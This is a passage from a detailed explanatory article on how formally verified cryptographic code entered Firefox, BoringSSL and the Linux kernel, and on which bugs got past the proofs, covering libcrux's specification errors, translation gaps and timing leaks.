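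Engineers who use Fiat-Crypto in a browser therefore still write some sensitive code themselves. In BoringSSL's P-256 code (2026), handwritten functions read the bits of the secret number, pick the matching point from a table of 16, and call the verified additions in the right order. A mistake in any of these functions could give a wrong result or leak the key, even if every field operation is correct.

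## How did the verified code get into Firefox, Chrome and Linux?

Around the end of 2017, Mozilla agreed to ship verified code in NSS, Google in BoringSSL, and Jason Donenfeld in WireGuard, a VPN that was then still an add-on to the Linux kernel. All three started with Curve25519.

### Mozilla's conditions

By 2017, Mozilla's NSS library was full of legacy code. According to *HACL∗ in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018), a joint talk by Mozilla and Project Everest, Mozilla could have redesigned the library from scratch, as Google had done with BoringSSL, or spent more money and hired more people. It decided to keep NSS and replace the code step by step with verified versions.

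In a 2018 blog post, *Shipping (some) HACL∗*, a Mozilla engineer listed the conditions for accepting such code. The code had to be correct and no slower than what it replaced. Reviewers had to be able to read and modify it. It had to run on every platform NSS supports, or NSS had to keep other code for the remaining platforms. Fixes had to be easy to transfer in both directions between NSS and HACL*, and the proof tools had to run inside Mozilla's own testing system.

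Speed was the easiest condition to meet. On 64-bit machines, Mozilla measured 19,500 Curve25519 multiplications a second with the HACL* code and 15,100 with the old code. Mozilla announced that the new code was "almost 20%" faster, but by its measurements, the code did 29% more multiplications a second and took 23% less time for each.

Making the generated code readable took more work. The first files contained empty branches, code that could never run, poor variable names and unnecessary temporary variables. Mozilla's reviewers pointed out these problems in ordinary code review, and the HACL* team improved KreMLin, the translator from F* to C, which made later files cleaner too. KreMLin also used to omit all parentheses that C does not require. According to Project Everest, this made arithmetic hard to read and could trigger compiler warnings.

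The C code that KreMLin generated still lacked const, the keyword for data that a function must not change, and contained pointless type conversions. The Mozilla engineer admits that reviewers accepted code they would have rejected from a human programmer. Mozilla changed only the formatting of the files.

Mozilla relied on the HACL* proofs to show that the F* code matched its specification, and on people to check the rest. Reviewers could compare the F* specification with the intended mathematics. They also ran the usual test cases and read the C code for mistakes that KreMLin might have introduced.

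NSS runs on many more systems than a research library normally does. Mozilla's automated tests covered Windows, Linux and Mac on several kinds of processor, but not BSD or Solaris, where the new code caused a few problems. The file that connects HACL*'s vector operations to the processor's instructions needed several revisions before it worked everywhere. Mozilla sent fixes for the verified C to the HACL* project and then took a new copy, rather than patching the code itself, so NSS can fall behind HACL*. In a Mozilla bug thread, a developer who needed PowerPC support pointed out that HACL* had added it a year earlier, but NSS still seemed to have the older file.

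To meet the last and most unusual condition, Mozilla's test servers reran the HACL* proofs on every change to NSS and compared the resulting C with the files in NSS. The test failed if somebody had edited a verified file by hand. Beurdouche and colleagues had warned that contributors could introduce bugs this way.

The comparison later caught such edits when Mozilla's developers altered several HACL* files while adding the post-quantum key exchange ML-KEM from Cryspen's Rust library libcrux. In *HACL∗ consistency check failures*, jcristau traced the mismatch with the published originals to that change. However, a version of the checking script on the code-search site Searchfox skips some files for the signature scheme Ed25519, with a note to remove the exceptions later.

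### Firefox releases

Firefox 57 came out in November 2017. On the 16th, Willison (2017) noted that Mozilla had become the first browser vendor to ship formally verified cryptography. The table lists the main releases since then.

| Firefox | Released | Verified code |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | November 2017 | Curve25519 |
| 60 | May 2018 | ChaCha20 and Poly1305 |
| 69 | September 2019 | Improved versions |
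| 77 | June 2020 | Faster 64-bit Curve25519 and ChaCha20-Poly1305 |
| 79 | July 2020 | The faster Curve25519 on Windows |
| 132 | October 2024 | ML-KEM-768 combined with Curve25519 |

Mozilla reported in 2020 that the new 64-bit Curve25519 code was about 27% faster than the previous version. Vector instructions doubled the speed of ChaCha20-Poly1305, and NSS falls back to simpler code on processors that lack them. The biggest gain was on 32-bit machines, where Mozilla replaced its Curve25519 code with a Fiat-Crypto version that was nearly ten times as fast. Firefox therefore now uses code from both projects. Curve25519 was a good first replacement because Mozilla's usage data showed that Firefox used it for key exchange more than any other curve.

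Firefox 132 was the first version to offer the final ML-KEM standard. jschanck, a Mozilla developer, switched the browser from an earlier draft after NIST published the standard. Firefox derives its key from both ML-KEM and Curve25519, so an attacker has to break both.

### BoringSSL accepted slower code

BoringSSL's engineers began with the field arithmetic for Curve25519. TrustedFirmware's *Add third_party/fiat from boringssl* includes a copy of their early instructions, which called for one command per operation, such as multiplication. The input file for 32-bit machines specified little more than the prime, the layout of the limbs and the order of the carries.

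P-256 followed in late 2017. The commit message for BoringSSL's *ec/p256.c* gives benchmarks, in operations per second, for an Intel server in Google's cloud and for a Nexus 4, a 32-bit phone.

| Operation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, 64-bit | 9,175 | 9,040 | −1% |
| Signing, 64-bit | 22,119 | 22,119 | 0% |
| Checking a signature, 64-bit | 8,508 | 8,611 | +1% |
| Key exchange, 32-bit | 241 | 146 | −40% |
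| Signing, 32-bit | 435 | 475 | +9% |
| Checking a signature, 32-bit | 359 | 351 | −2% |

The 64-bit differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but the phone's key-exchange speed fell by 40%. The commit's author attributed this to a change in how the code multiplies a point by a secret number. The old 32-bit code rewrote the secret number so that many of its digits were zero and then skipped those digits, which saved time but made the running time depend on the secret. The new code does the same work for every digit. So the slowdown came from removing that dependence, and probably not from the verified field arithmetic.

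Checking a signature involves only public numbers, so a timing leak there does no harm. BoringSSL's engineers added a separate function for public inputs and kept the old method for it. Otherwise, checking signatures on the phone would have become 60% slower.

BoringSSL's engineers accepted the new key exchange, although it would have failed Mozilla's speed condition. In the same change, they deleted a handwritten P-256 file of 1,674 lines.

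Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of browsers' HTTPS connections used their code. That estimate depends on Chrome's share of browsing and on how many of its connections run the generated code, which is fewer than the popularity of the two curves suggests. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, BoringSSL normally used separate assembly for P-256, so the generated C was used mainly on phones and in builds without assembly.

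### WireGuard and the dispute over Zinc

On 18 January 2018, Donenfeld announced in *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations* that WireGuard would use HACL*'s Curve25519 on 64-bit machines and Fiat-Crypto's on 32-bit ones. On a recent Intel laptop, the 64-bit function took 109,783 cycles instead of 121,794, and the 32-bit function took 232,710 instead of 411,588. The 32-bit code also needed much less stack space, which is scarce inside the kernel. On some machines, the old code had to request memory separately. WireGuard's other cryptographic functions stayed unverified for the time being.

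Donenfeld wanted WireGuard to become part of Linux, which already had a cryptographic subsystem. Code that needs encryption looks up an algorithm by name in this subsystem, then prepares and submits a request. The subsystem may pass the request to a hardware accelerator, which returns the result later. WireGuard always uses the same few algorithms, so it needed little of this flexibility, and Donenfeld also considered the interface slow and easy to misuse. He proposed Zinc, a small library of ordinary functions. Its Curve25519 code included the two verified C versions and faster, unverified assembly.

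The objections were mostly about the interface and who would control it. Other developers did not want two cryptographic libraries in one kernel. They asked whether Zinc's maintainer would accept algorithms that users needed but cryptographers disliked, and how WireGuard would use accelerators that work in the background. Donenfeld replied that Zinc would hold only a few widely useful functions, and that the existing subsystem could call them. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, agreed with Donenfeld's criticism of the old interface. He wrote, "I'm 1000% with Jason on this," according to a ZDNet article excerpted in Slashdot's *WireGuard VPN Is On Its Way To Linux*.

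Despite this support, Zinc had still not been merged by March 2019, when Donenfeld (2019) sent out the ninth version of the patches. That September, David Miller, who maintained the kernel's networking code, advised moving WireGuard to the existing subsystem and handling Zinc separately. In *WireGuard to port to existing Crypto API*, Donenfeld (2019) told the mailing lists that WireGuard "must" do this to get into Linux. Miller replied that he had only suggested it, and was annoyed that Donenfeld had made it public 20 minutes after their conversation.

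Other kernel developers were also looking for a compromise. In October, Biesheuvel, who worked on the existing subsystem, posted a patch that moved Zinc's two verified files into the kernel's general library directory. The Fiat-Crypto file had 864 lines and the HACL* file had 788. Torvalds merged the new library functions on 26 November 2019, according to the *History log of /linux/lib/crypto/curve25519-fiat32.c*. They were released in Linux 5.5 in January 2020, after a December pull request, *Crypto Fixes for 5.5* (2019), fixed a build problem they had caused. The name Zinc was gone, but Donenfeld thought most of the project's goals had been met. WireGuard itself entered the kernel in Linux 5.6, released in March 2020.

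The Linux kernel's copies differ from the originals. Donenfeld wrote in the commit message that he had adapted the generated C to the kernel and made it "generally less horrendous looking", while trying to keep its verified character. The proofs cover the files as the tools produced them, so kernel users also have to trust his edits.

The kernel's fastest Curve25519 code for Intel and AMD processors was still unverified assembly. It used the same approach as the Oliveira program in which testers had found critical bugs. In February 2020, Donenfeld (2020) replaced it with verified code from HACL* and Vale. On ten processors, the new code ranged from 1.3% slower to 1.6% faster. The change removed 2,254 lines and added 1,292, partly because Donenfeld dropped a variant that helped only one older generation of chips. The routine that multiplies the curve's fixed starting point, used for example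 to create a public key, still lacked a full proof. It is handwritten code on top of the verified field arithmetic. The replacement came too late for Linux 5.6 and went into 5.7.

### Why maintainers said yes

The adopters had a security motive. Donenfeld wrote that subtle, critical bugs in elliptic-curve code often go unnoticed for years. Mozilla and WireGuard had been interested in the new optimizations in Oliveira and colleagues' assembly, but the bugs deterred them. Python's developers adopted HACL* after the vulnerability CVE-2022-37454.

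The code had to be fast as well as secure. The Project Everest team recalls that many conversations with potential users would have been "non-starters" without strong performance. Verified code that matched or beat the old code's speed gave maintainers a second reason to switch. This mattered especially to engineers who could not read F* and so could not judge the proofs themselves.

Maintainers could also begin with only a few algorithms. Most cryptographic libraries have to be adopted whole, as HACL* did at first. After considerable engineering work, users could copy a handful of files into their own source code and get just the algorithms they wanted. Because the files were readable C, users could maintain them without the proofs if the research team ever broke up. They could also easily undo a replacement if they were unhappy with it.

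The HACL* team had to adapt its code to the programs that would call it. HACL* originally assumed that requests for memory always succeed, so for Python the team changed the code and the proofs to handle failed requests. Python also needed a single interface for all six functions of the Keccak family, which includes SHA-3. HACL* developers had used four different ways to report errors, and the team had to agree on one. Ordinary C programs come with no proof that they meet a verified function's input conditions, so the team made the functions check those conditions at run time.

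Much of this depended on people who knew both verification research and software engineering. Project Everest credits workshops on cryptographic software and internships at Mozilla. Donenfeld had talked with researchers from Inria and MIT in the week before WireGuard's announcement. Franziskus Kiefer, one of the Mozilla engineers on the 2018 talk, later worked at Cryspen on the hax tool for verifying Rust code. The Mozilla blog post describes cooperation as the most valuable lesson. Engineers have to learn some unfamiliar tools, and researchers have to learn more about compilers and platforms.

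The same conditions mattered for EverParse, another Everest product, which generates verified code for reading network messages. Microsoft's engineers would accept at most a 2% slowdown in the company's cloud networking software, and the generated code met that limit. There was often no published standard to work from, so the team had to reconstruct the message formats from the existing program. Microsoft then added all the proof tools to the Windows build system, so its developers can change a format description and generate new verified code themselves.

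Project Everest had less success with components that duplicated something its users already had. By 2025 no outside user had asked for EverCrypt's verified layer for choosing the fastest code on each processor. Most users already had their own code for this, which was unverified but covered more processors. Microsoft replaced Everest's TLS handshake in its QUIC code once Schannel, the TLS library in Windows, supported TLS 1.3. The team concluded that large replacements take too much work to integrate, even when designed to fit.

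These explanations come mainly from people who wanted the adoptions to succeed, and include little about projects that considered verified code and rejected it. But adopters also emphasized speed and cooperation in their accounts from 2017 and 2018, so the retrospective's emphasis on them is not just hindsight.

### How much of each library has proofs now?

At first, the proofs covered little of each project's cryptographic code. NSS had one verified algorithm in Firefox 57, BoringSSL had verified field arithmetic for two curves, and Linux 5.5 had two verified C versions of a single algorithm.

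NSS has changed the most. In June 2025 Project Everest counted about 17 algorithms in NSS that came from HACL*, plus the Vale assembly for Curve25519. In 2026 NSS 3.128 added ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, from libcrux, according to Mozilla's *NSS 3.128 release notes*. NSS 3.129 updated its copy of HACL* and added ML-KEM-512, the smallest of ML-KEM's three sizes. Mozilla also stopped reformatting the HACL* files in that version, according to its *NSS 3.129 release notes*.

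The largest gap in NSS's verification is AES-GCM, the cipher used for most secure web traffic. In 2020 Mozilla named GCM as a target for verification, but the Firefox source code on Searchfox still included Intel's assembly for both AES and GCM in 2026. In a typical connection, Firefox therefore uses verified code to agree on a key and unverified code to encrypt the web page.

In July 2026, BoringSSL's Fiat-Crypto directory contained files for only Curve25519 and P-256. Since 2017, engineers have added verified assembly for both curves and verified point operations for P-256, so the proofs cover more of each curve's code but few new algorithms. Chrome's post-quantum code is separate from this work. Cryspen announced a partnership with Google in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography*, but Cryspen (2025) still listed BoringSSL as a future step after its ML-KEM code had gone into NSS.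 By Cryspen's measurements, its version for recent Intel and AMD chips was about twice as fast as BoringSSL's.

In the Linux kernel, the verified code is still mainly Curve25519. Biggers (2025) combined its generic and processor-specific versions into one module in *lib/crypto*. The kernel's ChaCha20 and Poly1305 are largely handwritten assembly. In October 2026, the WireGuard kernel tree's change log recorded a fix for a mismatch that had been there since the code was new. The C declarations gave a message's length as a 32-bit number, but the assembly treated it as a 64-bit one. On two kinds of processor, Poly1305 would have given wrong results for inputs over 2 gigabytes, although nothing in the kernel passed it inputs that long. EverCrypt's proofs about calls from C to assembly are meant to rule out this kind of mismatch.

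Python started with HACL*'s hash functions and had added all its variants of HMAC by 2025. Other users include the Tezos blockchain, the voting software ElectionGuard, and Mbed TLS, a library for small devices.

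## Which bugs have got past the proofs?

A few bugs in verified libraries gave users wrong keys or made decryption fail, and those bugs were in code without proofs. Other errors were in specifications, in proofs that nobody had run, or in the translation tools. Some leaks happen at a level that the proofs do not describe. Researchers use the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with checked proofs and code that people trust without them.

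### Nine years of HACL*

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives a short record of bugs in HACL* from 2017 to 2026. The library has grown to 245,000 lines of F*, from which its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, called stubs, handle differences between platforms, such as the order in which a machine stores a number's bytes.

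Most of the bugs that users found were in the stubs, which add little more than 1% to the generated code. Users found them when they ran the library on machines that the project's tests did not cover. The team also twice found errors in its specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. In those two cases, F* had presumably accepted code that computed the wrong thing.

Bhargavan, a developer of the project, writes that large verified components have otherwise stayed free of bugs, but does not list individual bugs. However, the code has been in Firefox and Linux for years, and outside engineers have reviewed it and tested it on many platforms.

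### The unverified parts of libcrux

Libcrux, the Rust library that supplied Firefox's ML-KEM code, has had more trouble early on. It combines code from HACL* with newer post-quantum code, which its developers verify by translating the Rust to F* with hax.

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's code for the signature scheme ML-DSA generated different keys from the same seed on two ARM machines, according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). Some ARM chips have an instruction that combines two numbers with xor and rotates the result, which speeds up SHA-3. Libcrux had a replacement routine for chips without this instruction, but the routine passed its arguments incorrectly. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on SHA-3, so the wrong hashes led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa*. Bhargavan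 had written the routine and tested it only on newer machines, which never ran it. The proofs didn't catch the error because the routine's correctness was one of their assumptions.

Nadim Kobeissi, who had worked with Bhargavan on the TLS 1.3 models in 2017, then looked for more. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities, 11 of them new, in libcrux and hpke-rs, another library by the same developers, used for encrypting messages to a public key.

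| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| **Unverified code** | |
| Faulty replacement for an ARM instruction | Wrong keys and signatures on some machines |
| Different byte orders in versions for different processors | Failed decryptions in the messenger Signal |
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make the key predictable |
| Message counter with only 32 bits | Repeated nonces after 4.3 billion messages |
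| Two valid forms of each ECDSA signature | Anyone can turn one form into the other |
| Ed25519 seeds lose five random bits | 251 random bits instead of 256 |
| Wrong handling of a failed decryption | One bad ciphertext crashes the program |
| Wrong size limit in ML-DSA verification | Accepts some signatures that others reject |
| Wrong count check in ML-DSA verification | Accepts or crashes on malformed signatures |
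| **Specifications and proofs** | |
| Wrong constant in ML-KEM decompression | None in the shipped code |
| Missing step in ML-KEM encryption | None in the shipped code |
| False claim about 12-bit numbers | None in the shipped code |
| Multiplication defined as squaring | None in the shipped code |

The difference in byte order caused the decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing a conversation's keys. The faulty ARM replacement was a separate bug.

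In the failed-decryption bug, unverified code mishandled a correct result from verified code. The verified AES-GCM routine correctly reported an error when somebody had tampered with a message, but the handwritten Rust function around it responded by stopping the whole program. The function already contained the line to handle the error correctly, but a programmer had commented it out.

The counter bug was in hpke-rs, which numbers its messages to obtain nonces, values that must never repeat under the same key. It stored the count in 32 bits but checked for overflow against a limit that a 32-bit number can never reach. Rust would stop the program on overflow in a debug build, but in the release builds that people use, the counter silently went back to zero. An attacker who sees two messages with the same nonce can learn how their contents differ and, for AES-GCM, can forge further messages.

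The mistake in ML-DSA's size limit was equally simple. A signature contains a list of numbers, and in the smallest version of ML-DSA the verifier must reject the signature if any of them reaches 130,994 in absolute value. One factor in the code was 2 instead of 1, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format cannot encode anything above 131,072, so the check could never fail. An honest signer never produces a signature that breaks the correct limit, but a malicious one could make libcrux accept a signature that other libraries reject. That matters if, for example, several computers must agree on whether a transaction is valid.

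These bugs vary a lot in severity. Guessing 251 random bits is as infeasible as guessing 256, and many ECDSA libraries allow both forms of a signature. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026), Bernstein counts a signature bug as severe only if an attacker can quickly forge signatures on new messages of their choice, and neither ML-DSA bug meets that standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) had warned that the count bug might help forgers. RustSec's official advisory, *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (2026), also rates that bug as high severity, but because it can crash a program, and lists no effect on data integrity.

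Libcrux's developers fixed both ML-DSA bugs on 4 March 2026. Another emerged in May, in the code for Intel and AMD chips with AVX2 vector instructions. OSV's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) explains that an attacker could generate a malicious public key and get an invalid signature accepted under it. The advisory does not say whether the faulty function had a proof.

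### A wrong specification for ML-KEM

The four errors in specifications and proofs did not affect users, but they matter more for judging verification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes three of them, including one in the decompression formula.

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers modulo 3329. To keep ciphertexts short, it compresses each number to d bits, and the receiver converts the result y back to an approximation of the original by multiplying it by 3329/2^d and rounding. A program can round a division by N by adding N/2 and then dropping the remainder. Here N is 2^d, so the correct formula is

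    (3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

The specification in libcrux had this instead:

    (3329·y + 1664) / 2^d

The number 1664 belongs in the formula for compression, which divides by 3329, and somebody apparently copied it from there. For d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 1/2, which rounds down to 0, while the specification gives 1664/2 = 832. For y = 1, the standard gives 1665 and the specification gives 2496.

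ML-KEM uses d = 1 for the bits of the secret message. It encodes 0 as 0 and 1 as 1665, which are as far apart as possible modulo 3329. Encryption adds small random errors, and the receiver decodes each number to the bit whose encoding is closer. But 832 is the last number that decodes to 0, and 2496 is the last that decodes to 1. A program that followed the specification would therefore decode a bit incorrectly whenever the error was positive.

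The Rust code in libcrux used the correct formula, so it did not match its specification, and F* should have rejected the proof. But F* lets developers "admit" a module, which makes F* accept the module's claims without checking them. The build files admitted the module that connects ML-KEM's encryption code to the specification, yet the project's status page listed that module as fully verified. If the check had been on, the proof would have failed and led someone to the wrong constant. Running the specification on standard test cases, as the EverCrypt team did with its own, would very likely have exposed it too.

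The specification had another error. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed representation, similar to a Fourier transform, and has to convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. The specification left out this conversion for one part of the ciphertext. The Rust code included it, and a comment above the code described it correctly. Both errors had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

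One proof included a false lemma, which stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers returns only values that fit in one bit. A developer had added the lemma in a change meant to remove an unproved claim, and had probably copied it from the one-bit version of the function. F* would reject the lemma if it checked it, but the build skipped that module by default because it was on a list of slow modules. Symbolic Software found no automated test that turned the check on.

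The last of the four bugs was in a file that describes AVX2 instructions to F*. The file defined the product of x and y as x times x. It hid this definition from the solver and listed facts about multiplication as axioms, which F* accepts without proof. The axioms are true of ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor does, so a proof that uses only the axioms could still be right about the real code. Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof using them rests on false statements therefore seems too strong. But nobody had checked the axioms against the definition, and a later proof that used both could have established any statement, including a false one.

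### Did anyone find a bug in verified code?

Bhargavan responded to the first of Kobeissi's findings in a post on 12 February 2026. He wrote that libcrux is a young library with both verified and unverified code, and that the documentation of each part records what the developers have proved. He added, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors as a rebuttal the same day.

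Much of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code. None of the four errors made the shipped code wrong, so Bhargavan's sentence can be defended if it refers only to code that runs. But a user who read "fully verified" on the status page would expect that F* had checked the code against a specification and that the specification was correct. Neither was true for parts of ML-KEM. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the repository must pass verification again before the developers accept it, which is hard to reconcile with build files that skip the slow modules. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, the proofs are checked for 58.4% of the ML-KEM code.

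The two sides also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes, and then adopted them under the chief executive's name. Others objected to Kobeissi's behaviour, and Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes someone who felt that it was neither "in good faith" nor proportional. Cryspen filed its own advisories in March, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. Bhargavan told *The Register*, "we did not do great with these advisories."

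Cryspen has since become more careful in its claims. It now says on the libcrux product page that verification removes bugs from "large sections" of the code, and it calls the library a pre-release in the documentation. In June 2026 it moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off named CE Labs.

Cryspen offers paid support for libcrux. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. These commercial interests are a reason to be wary of how each company describes the other, but they hardly affect the technical findings, which anyone can check, for example by working out 1664/2.

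### Amazon proves less about its C code

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. Both had the same types of failure, but Amazon handled them better by documenting its assumptions, running the proofs automatically and saying clearly what they cover.

Amazon's ML-KEM code comes from mlkem-native, whose documentation states that there is no machine-checked proof that the C code computes the right answer. A tool called CBMC proves that the C code is free of memory errors, integer overflows and similar faults. The assembly routines have proofs of functional correctness, memory safety and secret independence in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose trusted core has only about 400 lines. Amazon Web Services (2026) counted 191 proofs for the C code of ML-KEM and 36 for its assembly. libcrux's developers were trying to prove more about their main code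 than Amazon did, but Amazon described what it had proved more accurately.

The documentation also describes a risk where the two sets of proofs meet. When C code calls an assembly routine, CBMC relies on a short description of the routine, which people copy by hand from the HOL Light version. For one routine, HOL Light proves that inputs of at most 8,191 give outputs of at most 23,594. The CBMC description expresses the same limits as below 8,192 and below 23,595. An off-by-one error in copying could make the combined argument false, even though both tools had accepted their own part. Another risk is that the HOL Light proofs apply to exact bytes of machine code, and some assemblers produce different bytes from the same source. The project lists tools to check for both problems as future work.

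### Can people trust the translation from Rust?

Even a fully checked libcrux proof is about F* code that hax has generated from the Rust. If hax changes the program's meaning, the proof may not apply to the code that runs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) looked for such cases. Hax rewrites a program in 35 unverified steps, and the F* library behind it declares 113 operations, about 19% of its model of integers, without defining them.

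Symbolic Software wrote five small programs with gaps that hax does not report. In one, an Ed25519 routine should clear the top bit of a secret number but sets it. The next line makes F* assume that the bit is clear, which contradicts the code. Anything follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts every later claim in the function. The program still produces valid signatures, so ordinary tests pass.

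Another program contains the loop from ML-DSA signing that discards candidate signatures until one is safe to publish. Without this loop, signatures would gradually reveal the secret key. F* requires a justification that a loop ends, and if the programmer gives none, hax inserts a placeholder that makes it impossible to prove anything about the result. F* did not fully accept this program, but Symbolic Software says that developers usually admit modules with such loops.

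A third program concerns ChaCha20, which rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. Hax's library doesn't define what a rotation does, so Symbolic Software argues that F* would accept a version that rotates by the wrong amounts. This is true if the developer proves only that the program cannot crash. But if the developer tries to prove that it matches a specification that uses the same rotation function with the right amounts, the proof would fail, because F* could not show that rotating by 15 bits equals rotating by 16.

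All five programs were written to demonstrate a weakness, and none is a bug in libcrux. A reviewer can also search the source for assumptions like the one about the Ed25519 bit. According to the critique, hax does verify arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of rounds. The critique implies that hax belongs in the trusted computing base, along with every assumption that developers add.

Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about the loop placeholder before publishing, and said the fix was a single line. For the deeper problems, it recommended translating from a later stage of compilation, as the tool Aeneas does. Cryspen has since added a way to translate Rust to Lean through Aeneas. Bhargavan had mentioned experiments with Lean two months before the critique, so the addition was probably not a direct response to it.

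### A machine-checked security proof that was wrong

All of these errors concern whether code computes the right function. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) also found flaws in a machine-checked security proof for Line-Point Zero-Knowledge, a protocol for proving a statement without revealing the secret behind it. In 2023 a team that included Pereira had modelled the protocol in EasyCrypt, proved it secure and compiled it to OCaml.

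The proof was supposed to guarantee soundness, which means a cheating prover cannot convince an honest verifier of a false statement. Oechsner and colleagues found that the team had got this part wrong, and demonstrated an attack that makes honest verifiers accept false statements. The proof was also supposed to guarantee that the verifier learns nothing about the secret, but the formal definition was too weak for protocols like this one, in which the prover sends a single message, and it allowed the verifier to recover the secret. Oechsner and colleagues also found a gap in the paper proof that the EasyCrypt version was based on.

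These errors were worse than the ones in libcrux's specifications because the implementation was insecure. Early proofs for QUIC similarly missed an attack because nobody had stated the property it violated. EasyCrypt can check that a conclusion follows from a model, but people have to judge whether the model describes the protocol and the attacker they have in mind.

### Timing leaks in compiled code

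A correct proof of secret independence can also fail to protect the running program. The proofs for HACL* and libcrux cover source code, and compilers can undo the protection. For example, if the code uses a mask to pick one of two values, a compiler may detect that the mask is always all ones or all zeros and use a branch instead. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux, like other libraries, has this problem, and that its developers rely on careful coding to limit it. Mlkem-native's developers hide some values from the compiler to prevent such optimizations. They also compile the C code with many compilers and test the results for leaks. Their proofs for assembly avoid the problem because they cover the final machine code.

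Other leaks need no branch at all. In late 2023 researchers published KyberSlash, a timing flaw in the reference code for Kyber, as people called ML-KEM before it became a standard. To decode a message bit, the receiver compresses a number x that depends on the secret key:

    (2·x + 1664) / 3329

The reference code used an ordinary division here. On many processors, division takes longer for some inputs than for others, so the time can reveal something about x. Compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication and a shift, which removes the leak, but they don't always.

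This code has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets, so it would pass a check that looks only for those. HACL*'s secret integers do not allow division, which rules the flaw out, and mlkem-native's proofs for assembly also treat division as a possible leak. A proof therefore catches KyberSlash only if it counts division among the instructions that can leak secrets. The flaw was common enough that Symbolic Software found it in its own Kyber library. Cryspen says its development method helped it find a new timing bug while working on ML-KEM.

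Speculative execution is harder to deal with. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts running the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache, where an attacker may be able to detect it. A program can therefore leak a secret through instructions whose results the processor discarded. Mlkem-native's model of the processor leaves this out, along with the way some chips change their speed depending on the data they process.

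### Correct code for a weak scheme

The proofs in browsers also don't establish whether a scheme is hard to break. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in 60 hours while working with one researcher. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

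If an attack on a scheme was meant to take 2^128 steps, halving the scheme's strength in bits reduces that to 2^64, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. A perfectly verified implementation of HAWK would have had the same weakness, because it would have computed the same signatures. A security proof may not help either, because the problem it relies on may be easier to solve than people thought. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage.

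Combining two schemes gives some protection against this. Firefox already does this for key exchange, and Bernstein argues for doing the same with signatures, so that a forger has to break both ML-DSA and an older elliptic-curve scheme. The combination also helps if the ML-DSA code has a bug. Bernstein estimates that it would leave far fewer keys breakable, even for some years after the first quantum attack.

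### What the proofs do catch

One of Bernstein's examples shows how bad a bug inside the arithmetic can be. An ML-DSA signer has a secret polynomial s with 256 coefficients. For each signature, it computes z = c·s + y and publishes z, where c is public and y is random and hides s. The first software for Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, used each random number for two neighbouring coefficients of y. Subtracting the matching coefficients of z therefore makes y disappear:

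    z_0 − z_1 = (c·s)_0 − (c·s)_1

This is a linear equation in the coefficients of s. One signature gives 128 such equations and a second gives another 128, which is generally enough to solve for all 256 coefficients. (ML-DSA's smallest version has four such polynomials, and the same method works for each.)

Bernstein put this bug into ML-DSA software with a small change. The modified software worked with other ML-DSA software and passed typical tests, but an attacker who had the public key and two signatures could start forging more after a second on a laptop. Copying a line of code and forgetting to change one index is enough to cause the bug. A proof of functional correctness would rule it out if the proof covered the code that generates the random vector y, because the standard prescribes a separate random number for each coefficient of y.

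Proof attempts have also exposed errors that reviewers and tests had missed. According to Positive Technologies' *Apple has published the formal verification results for its implementations*, Apple and Galois found a missing step in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA assembly while verifying it. *GCD* (Arquint, 2026) found that a function in Go's standard library did not match the proof cited in its comments.

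The Go function takes numbers a and n and finds an A such that A·a leaves remainder 1 modulo n. Go uses it to make RSA keys. According to the comments, the function was a copy of the one in BoringSSL, whose algorithm has a proof in the Fiat-Crypto project. The algorithm starts with u = a, v = n, A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 and D = 1, and gradually makes u and v smaller while preserving two equations:

    u = A·a − B·n
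    v = D·n − C·a

When u and v are both odd and v is at least as large as u, it subtracts u from v, replaces C with A + C and replaces D with B + D. It then subtracts n from C and a from D to keep the numbers small, but only if A + C is at least n. The two subtractions cancel in the second equation, so they must happen together.

Go's version checked separately whether each subtraction was needed. For example, when a = 1 and n = 3, v is 2 and C is 1 after the first subtraction. C is below n, so it stays as it is. But D is also 1, which is not below a, so Go subtracts a from D and gets 0. The second equation then gives v = 0·3 − 1·1 = −1, although v is 2.

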